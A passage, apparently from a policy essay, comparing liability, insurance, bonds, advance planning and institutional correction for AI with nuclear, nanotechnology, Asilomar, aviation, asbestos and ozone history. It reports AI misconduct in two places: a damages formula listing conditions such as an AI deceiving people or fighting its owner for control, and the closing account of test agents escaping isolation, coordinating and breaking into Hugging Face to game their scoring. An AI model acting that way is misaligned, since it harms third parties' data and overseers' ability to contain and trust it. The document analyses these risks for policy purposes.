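*H* is the harm to the victims. *M* is a fixed sum that makes even a nearly harmless incident costly, and *F* is a multiplier greater than one. Legislators would choose both. *N* is how many of eight conditions helped to cause the harm:

1. The AI was improving itself.
2. It acted as an agent.
3. It could do a wide range of tasks.
4. It deliberately deceived people.
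5. Its owner monitored it negligently.
6. Its values changed greatly.
7. It fought its owner for control of itself.
8. It stole other people's property.

If *M* is $1 million, *F* is 3 and the victims lose $99 million, the developer would owe $100 million with none of the conditions present, $900 million with two, $8.1 billion with four and about $656 billion with all eight. The damages rise steeply as an incident more closely resembles the disaster.

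Hanson chose a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil replied that the choice of conditions looked arbitrary, that they were unlikely to deserve equal weight, and that juries would still have plenty of discretion because many of the conditions were matters of degree. The formula is also slightly dated, because leading AI products now routinely act as agents on a wide range of tasks, so many ordinary accidents might meet two conditions from the start. But a developer could work out roughly what it would owe without waiting for a jury to estimate the chance of human extinction.

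Even Yudkowsky said he could see the policy helping if governments enforced it worldwide. A reply on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Foom Liability*, describes an initial impression of the policy as a near-total ban on advanced AI, but endorses it as a modest improvement on a pause. It suggests requiring the most ambitious developers to carry $10 billion to $100 billion of insurance.

### Compulsory insurance

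Insurance can give a company a reason to be careful even if the company could never pay for an accident itself. Suppose a small developer worth $2 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 billion in harm. Without insurance, its expected liability is at most $20 million. If the law makes it buy full cover, an insurer that understands the risk will charge at least $500 million. The developer must then make its product safer to bring down the premium, or decide that the product isn't worth selling.

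Weil would connect this to licensing. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do, and the developer could release the model after finding an insurer willing to cover that amount. By February 2026 he was proposing requirements that rise with a model's dangerous abilities, according to a notice for his talk at Harvard (2026). Insurers are cautious by profession, so they might also restrain a developer whose managers don't believe in the danger.

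The method does much less for the largest risks. As Weil understood it in 2024, insurance policies tended to stop at around $10 billion, which is roughly the cost of a thousand deaths at the value regulators place on a life. Even $100 billion of cover would raise the expected liability in the $10 trillion example only from $5 billion to $6 billion.

The largest AI companies also can't get as much insurance as they would like, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers as "regulating by withdrawal", by excluding AI from their policies and offering no standards that would make it insurable. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment that generative AI failed three of the industry's nine tests of insurability and had difficulty meeting five more.

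In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) expect these worries to prove exaggerated. Many existing policies cover AI accidents without mentioning AI, and they predict that specialised policies will grow as cyber insurance did. That is encouraging for ordinary accidents, but cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States, and a $10 trillion disaster would cost about six hundred times that amount.

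Making companies insure more also has a cost for the public. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could greatly increase the cost of insuring against injury and so hurt the people it is supposed to protect. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends easing liability for products that prove safer, such as future driverless cars, and reserving compulsory insurance and strict liability for certain uses of AI.

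### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Insurers would cover a reactor for only $60 million, while a 1957 government study estimated that a very bad accident could do $7 billion in property damage. Companies were reluctant to build reactors on those terms. Congress responded that year with the Price–Anderson Act, which promised a further $500 million from the government and capped liability at the total of $560 million, or 8 percent of the estimated damage.

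Congress later transferred most of the cost to the industry. A plant's owner must now buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors in the country must contribute, up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, this makes roughly $16 billion available. Liability ends at that amount, and Congress decides what to do about any further costs.

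After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The system handled that easily, but it has never had to cover a large accident. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen (about $190 billion), some twelve times the American fund. Removing a cap on liability doesn't increase the amount a company is able to pay. Japan had set no limit on the liability of the plant's owner, Tepco, but Tepco couldn't pay, and the government had to rescue it.

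The shared fund gives every owner a reason to care how the others run their reactors. After Three Mile Island, American utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and a customer-owned insurer considers the institute's ratings when setting premiums. Safety improved considerably in the following decades, but federal inspectors were also demanding improvements, so it is hard to tell how much insurance contributed.

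AI developers could set up a similar fund, but it might be less dependable. A utility can still sell electricity after an accident at another company's plant, but if an AI caused a catastrophe, the market value of every AI company could collapse just as its contribution came due.

A government backstop could pay the victims in that case. The United States has one for terrorism, which covers 80 percent of insurers' losses above a certain level, up to a yearly limit. But a company that expects the government to pay has less reason to be careful. The government could charge for the backstop according to the risk, but it would then need the same estimates that insurers find hard to make.

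### When insurers make companies safer

Insurance can also make companies more careless, since the insurer pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Worries about moral hazard delayed liability insurance for decades in many countries, and the Soviet Union did not allow it.

Trout (2025) asked in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* when the benefits outweigh this effect. Insurers can inspect their customers, charge the dangerous ones more, refuse to cover some practices and pay for safety research. But some have failed by underpricing policies to win customers, or by encouraging companies to tick boxes and hide information that might help someone sue.

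Trout found that insurance helps most where companies would otherwise be far too careless, as they often are with rare disasters that hurt outsiders. Customers may avoid a product that injures its users, but bystanders can't. He thinks AI developers are careless because they are racing for customers, their founders tend to be overconfident, and each would bear the full cost of safety research that its rivals could copy. One company's disaster could also ruin the reputation of them all.

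He thinks requiring every AI business by law to buy a little ordinary insurance would do little about this. He recommends one specialised insurer for the few leading developers, preferably a mutual, covering only the catastrophes that normal policies exclude. It would have no competitors to undercut, and any research it paid for would reduce claims from all its members. A developer could not use an insurer that it owned alone, because the risk would stay within the same company.

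Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, though it did not fund the research. His reasoning is sound within its limits, but the mutual would still have to price the risk of disasters that have never happened. The scenario exercises that Carpenter and colleagues propose might help. The mutual would also have great power, because a developer it refused to insure could not legally operate. Advocates of feedback object to giving a government committee that power, and a committee of established developers would also be tempted to keep out new rivals.

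### Bonds

A bond is money that a company hands over in advance and gets back if it keeps its promises. American coal companies, for example, must post bonds before they start surface mining, so there is money to restore the land even if they go bankrupt.

A bond that only paid for damage would add little for the $500 billion developer, which already stands to lose everything it has. A bond is more useful if the developer can lose it even when nobody is hurt. Suppose the developer posts a $20 billion bond and forfeits it for releasing a model before finishing the tests it promised. If auditors would catch this half the time, breaking the promise would cost the developer $10 billion on average. That is twice its expected liability for the catastrophe, and the penalty doesn't depend on a court or the company surviving.

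The bond would cost the developer money even if it behaved well. At a 5 percent return, tying up $20 billion means giving up $1 billion a year, which a small company could not afford. Somebody would also have to decide which tests were worth requiring, because a bond of this kind enforces a rule set in advance and can't be any better than that rule. Mining regulators know roughly what it costs to restore a hillside, but AI regulators have much less information to work from.

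### Which harms liability can govern

Liability works best when people can trace a harm to a company that can pay for it. In 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software and awarded the victims more than $240 million, Tufts Now reports. Tesla can afford that, and other carmakers can see what a similar failure would cost them. Most accidents with AI products can be traced and paid for in this way, as can nanomaterial injuries that appear quickly. Liability is less suited to diseases that take decades to appear, so preventing them depends more on testing beforehand.

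Liability could also deter some disasters too large for any company to pay for, if smaller failures with the same cause are common and legislatures allow much higher damages. Compulsory insurance would help most with small developers, whose assets fall far short of the harm they could do. All of this depends on legal changes that no American court or legislature has yet made.

Liability and insurance can't do much about a catastrophe that arrives without near misses. They also can't deter a terrorist who has no assets and expects to die, or a government that its own courts can't punish. The threat of prison might restrain a reckless executive whose company couldn't pay damages, but prosecution, like a lawsuit, requires a working court. If an assembler could destroy the biosphere within days of its first escape, any penalty would have to apply to something the developer did before the escape,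 such as breaking a containment rule.

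## What advance planning has achieved

The Foresight Institute wrote containment rules of this kind in 1999, when nothing that needed containing existed yet. It followed the example of biologists, who agreed on safety rules for gene splicing in the 1970s, and people who worry about AI now cite both efforts as models. Whether they are good models depends on what the planners foresaw, what they did about it, what happened next, and what would probably have happened without them. The last is the hardest to establish, and people who admire a plan often fail to consider it.

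### Rules for a machine that nobody built

About a dozen people, Drexler among them, drafted the Foresight Guidelines at a weekend workshop in Monterey, California. In the version that the Foresight Institute released for comment in 2000, the central rule was that an artificial replicator must be unable to copy itself in the wild. A designer could meet it in several ways:

- make the device depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not occur in nature, as Drexler had suggested
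- keep the building instructions elsewhere and broadcast them, so that the device can copy itself only while it receives the signal
- set a date on which the device stops working
- encrypt the instructions so that any copying error turns them into nonsense

The encryption was meant to prevent evolution. Bacteria evolve because they survive many copying errors, and a few errors make them hardier. If any error ruins the whole blueprint, no altered copy survives to spread.

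Compliance was voluntary, but the drafters suggested cheaper insurance for companies that followed the rules, and wanted to restrict the most advanced tools to developers who had agreed to the rules. Joy, who had just called for giving up this kind of research, proposed at a May 2000 discussion of the draft that developers be required to carry insurance.

The drafters hoped that organisations paying for nanotechnology research would adopt the Guidelines. In the sixth version, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) conceded that openly discussing long-term risks and regulation had "made acceptance difficult". By then he had turned the rules into scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments rated themselves from 0 to 5. Nobody was building a replicator, so a perfect score on the replicator rules would have changed very little in any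 laboratory.

Nobody has built a replicator, so the absence of escapes cannot be credited to the Guidelines. The Guidelines did help the planners correct their own understanding of the danger. By 2006 Jacobstein had adopted Drexler's later view that factories would not need self-copying machines, and he treated deliberate misuse as the main remaining threat from replicators.

In the same document, Jacobstein thought it "reasonable to assume" that regulators would deal systematically with the health risks of the nanoparticles already in shops and factories by extending existing rules. He and his colleagues had worked out in some detail how to contain an imaginary machine, but they largely left the risks of these particles to others.

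### Reynolds's three options

In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, Reynolds (2003), a law professor who had helped draft the Guidelines, compared three options for governments: a ban on nanotechnology, a military monopoly, and modest regulation of open civilian research.

He thought a ban would fail for much the same reasons Drexler gave. No clear line separated the forbidden research from useful work such as chip-making, and inspectors would have little to look for, because the main tools were computers and microscopes that laboratories often built themselves. A ban that stopped all but one project in 100,000 might also give the remaining project, perhaps run by a hostile government, a monopoly.

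For the military option, Reynolds looked at American nuclear secrecy, under which some information is "born classified", or secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. One small company with no government contracts tried to patent an invention and learned that its staff could not legally keep working with their own idea until investigators had cleared them. Reynolds expected worse trouble with nanotechnology, because far more people had the relevant knowledge. He also feared that secret programmes would make more mistakes, and that officials might decide who received a cure for cancer.

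The remaining option was modest regulation, modeled on that of biotechnology. Laboratories would contain any replicators, governments might license the riskiest work and control some exports, and professional culture would provide much of the remaining oversight. Reynolds valued professional norms because colleagues notice misconduct that an inspector would miss.

Reynolds's objection to a ban is strong where a field has no clear boundary. But a group that could hide its work from the police could also hide it from its colleagues, so concealment also weakens his preferred option. He accepted that abuse was a bigger problem than accidents and that each safeguard would be incomplete. If an assembler were cheap to develop in secret, none of the three options would reliably stop someone from misusing it. The United States chose something close to his third option, but for sunscreens and nanotubes,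 so his argument remains untested on assemblers.

### What Congress asked for

In the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* of 2003, the U.S. Congress authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for nanotechnology research and told the research programme to consider ethical, legal and environmental concerns, including the use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Congress wanted citizens' panels and other public discussions to inform the work. It ordered the National Research Council to study whether the country needed standards for self-replicating machines, their release into the environment, and technologies to defend against them.

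That was close to the Foresight Institute's agenda, and getting it into federal law was an achievement for people whom many scientists regarded as cranks. But the funding reflected other priorities. The Environmental Protection Agency's share of the sums in the Act was less than 1 percent, although other agencies also paid for safety research.

The required study appeared in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). Its committee concentrated on the health and environmental effects of existing nanomaterials and found very little research on them. Published studies of incidental fine particles, such as soot, outnumbered studies of engineered ones by about 100 to 1, and the committee warned that results for one kind could not easily be applied to the other. This focus was sensible because workers were already handling the materials, but Congress had asked about replicators,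 which were harder to study.

Social research grew much faster. In 2005 the National Science Foundation set up two centres to study nanotechnology in society, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, and funded teams at Harvard and the University of South Carolina. Most work on anticipatory governance was done at these centres and by these teams. In a 2010 review, *Innovative and Responsible Governance of Nanotechnology for Societal Development*, Roco, Harthorn and colleagues counted the new centres, journals and public discussions as progress. Several of the reviewers had run the programmes under review, so their criticisms are more credible than their praise. They wrote that voluntary schemes for companies to report on their nanomaterials had had "limited impact", and that innovation was moving ahead of regulation, partly because regulators were waiting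 for agreed definitions.

A new journal or a public meeting shows that people were thinking about the consequences of nanotechnology. The review contains much less evidence that this thinking changed a product, experiment or rule, which would be needed to show that it made anyone safer.

### The call for a moratorium

The ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that had campaigned against genetically modified crops, wanted governments to stop work on nanotechnology first and study it afterwards. In 2002 it asked heads of state to halt the commercial production of new nanomaterials. In January 2003 it went further and proposed shutting down all research on molecular manufacturing, according to Semiconductor Digest (2003).

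ETC Group's *Size Matters!* (2003) pointed out that regulators did not test the nanoscale version of a substance they had already approved in its ordinary form. Yet substances can behave differently at that scale, which is why companies wanted them. Nanoparticles were already in sunscreens, including some for babies, and two recent studies had suggested that nanotubes could damage the lungs of mice.

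Governments did not adopt the moratorium, but ETC had found a real gap. Three years later, the National Research Council's committee agreed that data on ordinary materials were a poor guide to nanoscale ones. In *Nanotech* (2004), ETC said that governments were "reluctantly and belatedly" conceding that their rules might be inadequate. Its campaign may have hastened this concession, though scientists and insurers were raising the same concerns. A full moratorium would have stopped many harmless products, and governments would have struggled to decide when to lift it, because so few researchers were doing the tests that could have settled the matter.

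### Nanotubes in mice

The strongest warning came in 2008, from the Edinburgh experiment comparing carbon nanotubes with asbestos. The researchers put fibres into the abdomens of mice, where the fibres touched the same kind of lining that surrounds the lungs. Long nanotubes and long asbestos fibres both quickly caused inflammation and scar-like lesions. Short asbestos fibres and short or tangled nanotubes did not, Science News reported in *Asbestos-like nanotubes*. The fibre's shape seemed to matter more than its material.

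The experiment did not show that nanotubes cause cancer in people. The mice had not inhaled them, and National Geographic's *Carbon nanotubes could behave like asbestos* noted that nobody knew whether enough inhaled fibres would reach the lining, or whether the lesions would turn into cancer. The next year a team in North Carolina found that nanotubes inhaled by mice reached the region where the asbestos cancer starts. The team's leader told Chemistry World, in *Carbon nanotubes found to accumulate in the same region of the lungs*, that there was still no evidence of cancer.

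Regulators used this kind of research. In 2013 the American institute for workplace safety recommended a very low limit on nanotubes in factory air, and in 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of long, rigid nanotube as possibly carcinogenic. Doctors had to learn the dangers of asbestos from generations of sick workers. The work on nanotubes is probably the clearest success of advance planning in nanotechnology, although the workplace limit was only a recommendation. It also depended on that earlier experience, because researchers knew from asbestos which fibres to test and where to put them.

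Jae-Young Choi, Gurumurthy Ramachandran and Milind Kandlikar estimated that American companies would have to spend between $249 million and nearly $1.2 billion to test 190 nanomaterials, or about $1.3 million to $6.2 million each. The low figure applies if most of the materials are safe and need only simple tests, and the high figure if all of them need thorough testing. According to Nanowerk's *Calculating the costs of testing for nanotechnology risks* (2009), the work could take as long as 53 years at the rate companies were then spending. That rate was a guess, because companies did not publish what they spent on studying hazards.

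The three researchers recommended testing in tiers, with cheap tests for every material and expensive ones only where the early results or the likely exposure were worrying. If a simple test costs $500,000 and a thorough one $6.2 million, giving all 190 materials the simple test and the most worrying fifth the thorough one would cost about $330 million. That is about 28% of the cost of testing them all thoroughly. Tiered testing is safe only if the cheap test catches the dangerous materials. A screening test that used only short or tangled nanotubes would have missed what the Edinburgh team found.

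Public funding for research on the risks of nanotechnology grew slowly. In 2005 the campaign group Environmental Defense asked the US federal government to spend $100 million a year on it, but the government planned to spend $38.5 million in 2006. Denison (2007) complained to Congress of a "growing disparity" between what the national programme said about risk and what it did. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that the budget for safety research had reached $123.5 million by 2012. Regulation took even longer. European law did not set explicit requirements for nanoscale forms of chemicals until 2020, and *Analysis of Nanomaterials on Biological and Environmental Systems and New Analytical Methods*, a 2022 paper, found no American law written specifically for testing them.

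### Did early engagement help?

In a 2023 article for The Conversation, Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley argue that nanotechnology "got it right" and that AI developers should learn from it. They say the field brought in critics, social scientists and members of the public early, and that the resulting partnerships and standards allowed it to thrive. On AI policy, by contrast, they write that the White House and the Senate had mostly consulted company heads and technical experts.

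Maynard helped to lead the American government's work on nanotechnology risks and later advised an independent project on the subject, so he knows the history well but also has a reason to judge it kindly. He was less satisfied in 2008, when he told Van Noorden, in *Mouse study confirms long straight nanofibres could pose a health risk*, that few companies had joined the voluntary reporting schemes in Britain and the United States.

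Other explanations make it hard to tell whether engagement helped nanotechnology to thrive. Much of the commercial success came in computer chips, and chip-makers had been shrinking their circuits for decades before anyone held a citizens' panel. Nanotechnology also avoided what its supporters had feared, a backlash as large as the one against genetically modified food. But a 2008 poll for the project that Maynard advised found that about half of American adults had heard nothing at all about nanotechnology, and people seldom protest against ingredients they don't know about. The engagement reached officials, scientists and campaigners but not most of the public, so it can hardly have calmed the public as a whole.

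Participants in early discussions of nanotechnology pressed for toxicity research before anyone had linked an illness to nanotubes, and governments eventually funded more of it. Without their efforts, the research would probably have started later and been smaller. There is little evidence that the discussions would have restrained a company determined to build something dangerous, because that was never tested.

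### Szilard's secret

Leo Szilard recognised a real danger very early. In 1933, the physicist, a refugee from Germany living in London, realised that a neutron might release more neutrons from an atom and so start a chain reaction. He patented the idea in 1934. To keep it secret, he offered the patent to the War Office, which saw no need for secrecy, and then to the Admiralty, which accepted it in 1936.

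In *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), Katja Grace examined Szilard's case to learn whether people had ever acted usefully against a technological risk many years away. She wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Szilard correctly predicted both the chain reaction and its military importance more than a decade before Hiroshima. But Grace concluded that his patent on the chain reaction neither kept the idea from other physicists nor interested the armed forces in it.

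After German chemists discovered nuclear fission in uranium at the end of 1938, Szilard tried a different approach and asked physicists to stop publishing their work on fission. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused, and in the spring of 1939 they reported that splitting uranium released extra neutrons. Within weeks, German scientists had alerted two government departments to the possible uses of fission.

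Szilard had more success in 1940, when he persuaded a reluctant Fermi to withhold their finding that pure graphite absorbed few neutrons and would therefore work in a reactor. In Germany, the physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite that was probably impure and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The German programme relied instead on heavy water, which came from a single factory in Norway that the Allies repeatedly attacked. If Fermi had published, Bothe might have discovered his mistake.

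This is one of the few cases in which secrecy may have delayed a dangerous technology, but the effect is uncertain. Some German scientists understood the problem of impurities, and cost also influenced the choice of heavy water. The German government never committed anything like the resources that the United States did, so it would probably not have had a bomb by 1945 even with good graphite. Secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, guessed the reason, and wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a bomb programme.

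Szilard's other plan succeeded, but with results he did not want. In 1939 he helped Einstein write the letter that warned President Roosevelt of a possible German bomb and encouraged the American effort. Haydn Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, criticises the assumption behind that effort, that the Allies were in a race with Germany. The German army had given up on building a bomb in time for the war by 1942, so the Allied scientists spent years racing a rival that had largely dropped out. Szilard had foreseen the technology correctly but misjudged what other people would do with it, and he spent the summer of 1945 trying to stop his own side from using the weapon on Japanese cities.

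### Asilomar

The Foresight Institute wanted to imitate biologists who had paused their own risky experiments. In the early 1970s Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists feared that the altered bacterium might spread cancer, and he agreed to wait. In 1974 Berg and several colleagues publicly asked biologists everywhere to suspend the riskiest experiments. By Reynolds's account, most did so until scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on how to resume.

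Their recommendations led to the containment rules that Morone and Woodhouse admired. The rules applied only to researchers with federal funding, but many companies submitted their work for review anyway. No epidemic followed, and a large industry grew up. Reynolds considered this the most successful control of a technology in the twentieth century.

Grace was more cautious in a companion study, *The Asilomar Conference* (2015). She found that the scientists had been worried about experiments they could already do, so we can learn little from the conference about preparing for a danger decades away. The dangers they feared turned out to be practically nonexistent, and experts still disagree about whether they should have known that at the time. She thought the conference had improved laboratory safety in general. It had also plausibly helped biologists avoid stricter laws, which is a benefit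 only if those laws would have been a mistake.

Other critics object that the meeting's organisers excluded biological weapons and the alteration of human genes from the agenda. The historian Susan Wright has argued that this reduced a political question to a technical one that biologists could answer by themselves. The omission of weapons looks especially serious now, because in the 1970s the Soviet Union began a huge secret programme that used genetic engineering to develop biological weapons, despite having signed the treaty banning them.

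The calm that followed may also have had a drawback. Reynolds notes that Americans hardly discussed genetically modified products in the 1980s and early 1990s, which left opponents free to shape public opinion once the food reached the shops.

### When nothing goes wrong

The absence of a disaster is weak evidence that a plan worked. No epidemic followed the Asilomar rules, but there might not have been one without them.

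Suppose that before any experiments begin, people estimate a 20 percent chance that gene splicing is dangerous, and think it equally likely that the safety rules work or are useless. If gene splicing is dangerous, the chance of a disaster is 10 percent if the rules work and 50 percent if they are useless. The overall chance of avoiding a disaster is then 98 percent if the rules work and 90 percent if they are useless. So if no disaster happens, the chance that the rules work rises only from 50 percent to about 52 percent. Even if people had been certain that gene splicing was dangerous, it would rise only to about 64 percent.

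The evidence is better when people have seen a precaution work. The containment building at Three Mile Island kept most of the radiation in after the reactor failed, so engineers know that it helped. Biologists could also test the danger directly. In the late 1970s, American researchers put DNA from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. This was a good reason to relax the rules, but it also means that the rules probably hadn't prevented an epidemic.

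The early caution could still have been reasonable, just as it is reasonable for a driver who never crashes to wear a seat belt, because nobody can know beforehand which journeys will be safe. The rules delayed some experiments and required extra equipment, and biologists dropped most of them as evidence came in. A plan that was far more burdensome or could not be undone would need a better justification than the absence of disaster.

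### A plan overtaken by ChatGPT

The European Union has had to change its plan for regulating AI, the AI Act, repeatedly as events made it outdated. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed to regulate AI mainly according to its use. The draft would have banned a few practices, such as some "social scoring" of citizens by governments, and required testing, records and human oversight for high-risk uses such as choosing job applicants. The Commission expected the list of high-risk uses to need updating, so it asked for the power to add new ones, but only within eight areas, such as education and policing.

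The plan assumed that a developer would know what its system was for. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, can write a poem, mark an essay or screen a job applicant, and its maker does not choose which of these it is used for. European governments had by then begun to discuss general-purpose systems, but the original draft included no separate duties for such systems. Legislators added these duties before they settled the final text in December 2023. Companies must document their general-purpose models, and companies with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce any serious risks to society.

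The legislators were partly lucky, because ChatGPT arrived while they were still negotiating. But having a draft saved time. The Act took about forty months from proposal to law, so if the Commission had started only when ChatGPT appeared and worked at the same pace, there would have been no law until the spring of 2026. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. It is too early to say whether they have prevented any harm.

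Europe has been slower to act on the dangers it foresaw best. The Commission described these risks more than five years ago, but its main remedy for them has yet to apply. Most duties for high-risk uses were due to begin in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late, and businesses complained about the cost. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July, days before the deadline. It postponed the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

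The same amendment banned "nudification" apps and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, neither of which the 2021 draft had prohibited. Around the start of 2026, people caused an outcry by using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised pictures of real women and children from ordinary photographs. The draft had dealt with realistic fake images mainly by requiring a label, which does little for a woman whose neighbours have seen a fake nude of her. Legislators were already revising the Act to delay other parts of it, and they used the opportunity to add the ban. It applies from 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the outcry.

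## How quickly institutions correct themselves after harm

Eleven months from an outcry to an enforceable ban is quick for a regulator. It helped that everyone could see the fake pictures and knew which chatbot had made them. Other corrections have taken a few days or most of a century. To see where the time goes, it helps to break a correction into five delays:

1. detection, from the first harm until somebody notices it
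2. attribution, until people know what caused it
3. decision, until somebody with the power to act chooses a remedy
4. enforcement, until the people causing the harm comply
5. effect, until the harm falls

Most of the five years between Vioxx's approval and its withdrawal went into establishing whether the drug caused heart attacks. By 2000, a year after approval, a trial had found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking an older painkiller. Merck suggested that the older drug protected the heart. Ruling out that explanation required comparing Vioxx with a placebo. In 2004 such a comparison showed that Vioxx itself raised the risk, and Merck withdrew it about a week later.

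A delay does more damage when a technology is spreading fast. Suppose a product injures 100 people in its first year, and injuries double every year along with its use. After five years it will have injured 3,100 people, so correcting it after four years, when the total is 1,500, would prevent about half of those injuries.

### Aviation, asbestos and ozone

| | Boeing 737 MAX | Asbestos in Britain | Ozone-depleting chemicals |
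|---|---|---|---|
| Harm begins | October 2018 | by the 1880s | by about 1980 |
| Detection | same day | 1898 | 1985 |
| Attribution | November 2018 | 1930 | 1974 in theory, 1987 by measurement |
| Decision | March 2019 | 1931 (dust rules), 1999 (full ban) | 1987 |
| Enforcement | same week | patchy until about 1970; ban from 1999 | from 1989 |
| Effect | immediate | deaths still near their peak in the 2010s | Antarctic recovery expected around 2066 |

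Commercial aviation is the strongest case for learning from failure. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of death per boarding worldwide fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

Plane crashes rarely go unnoticed, and flight recorders usually survive them. Investigators in most countries work separately from the regulator, have a legal right to the evidence, and look for causes without assigning blame. Airlines also learn from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had told TWA's. In response, the US government set up a confidential system, run by NASA, through which pilots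 at any airline can report near misses.

Even so, aviation can be slow at the third step. After a new 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration warned pilots within nine days that a faulty sensor could make the plane's software push its nose down. But the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, even though agency analysts estimated that without a fix there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. A second crash in March 2019 killed 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and the United States did so two days later.

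Britain was slow to correct the harm from asbestos. A factory inspector, Lucy Deane, described the harm from its sharp dust in 1898. In 1930 a government study found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined, and Parliament introduced dust rules a year later. But the rules covered only part of the industry, and inspectors brought only two prosecutions under them before 1968. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, typically appears decades after exposure, so manufacturers could always reply that the sick had worked in worse conditions than current workers did. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, and about 2,500 people a year were still dying of mesothelioma in the 2010s. A Dutch study estimated that the Netherlands would have had about 34,000 fewer victims if it had banned asbestos in 1965, when the link to mesothelioma was plausible but unproven,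 instead of in 1993.

In the ozone case, by contrast, the explanation came before the evidence of harm. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most sprays containing these gases in 1978, but the world as a whole did little. In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about a third. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, before researchers had published the measurements that established the cause.

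Planning and feedback both helped protect the ozone layer. Scientists had already theorized that CFCs could destroy ozone, so they had a likely cause to investigate when the ozone hole appeared. Governments that had not acted on the theory acted because of the hole. The first version of the Montreal Protocol only halved the use of the main CFCs, but it included regular reviews, and by 1992 its members had agreed that rich countries would stop producing them by 1996. Action was also easier because only a few companies made the gases and they could develop substitutes.

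Like the industry that made those gases, AI has a handful of leading developers. Its failures can be as sudden as plane crashes, but it lacks aviation's long record of similar accidents. Investigators made flying safe by studying hundreds of crashes, each of which left the rest of the industry intact.

### Warnings that came true

Asbestos and ozone each have a chapter in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a study by the European Environment Agency. The first volume, published in 2001, covers 14 hazards, and the second, published in 2013, adds 20 more. In many cases, someone gave a credible warning years or decades before governments acted. The agency concluded that governments should act on weaker evidence than they usually demand.

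Critics replied that the editors had picked cases in which the warning was right. For the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 supposed false alarms, meaning cases in which a government had regulated something harmless. They accepted only four as false alarms: the 1976 American campaign against swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a maize blight. Most of the others turned out to be real risks, unsettled questions, or alarms that had never led to regulation.

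That count is a good answer to people who recite lists of needless scares. But the 88 were a collection of disputed examples, and a false warning that governments ignored could not be counted, so it doesn't show that only four in 88 warnings are false. The researchers who classified the examples also had to use judgement, and they favoured precaution. The second volume has a chapter on brain tumours from mobile phones, but in 2024 a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no such link.

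To illustrate the selection problem, suppose scientists issue 100 warnings and 10 are right. A historian who starts from the 10 disasters will find an ignored warning behind every one, while an official who had acted on all 100 warnings would have been wrong 90 times. Acting on them all could still have been the better policy. If a precaution causes a loss of 1 unit and a disaster causes a loss of 20, acting on every warning loses 100 units and ignoring them all loses 200. The better policy depends on how often warnings are right and how the two losses compare. The agency's histories are much better evidence about the losses from delay than about how often warnings are right.

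### The break-in at Hugging Face

A recent AI incident allows a more detailed look at the five delays. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony by METR's president, Chris Painter, that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents. OpenAI intended them to work separately and without internet access. Roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. The damage was small. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets.

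The agents did it to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI, most of them already had the right answers but kept going because they wrongly believed that the scoring also checked how they had found those answers.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. An alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and its staff connected the two events on 20 July. The company told the public the next day, but detection and attribution had taken nine days, as long as it took to warn pilots after the first 737 MAX crash.

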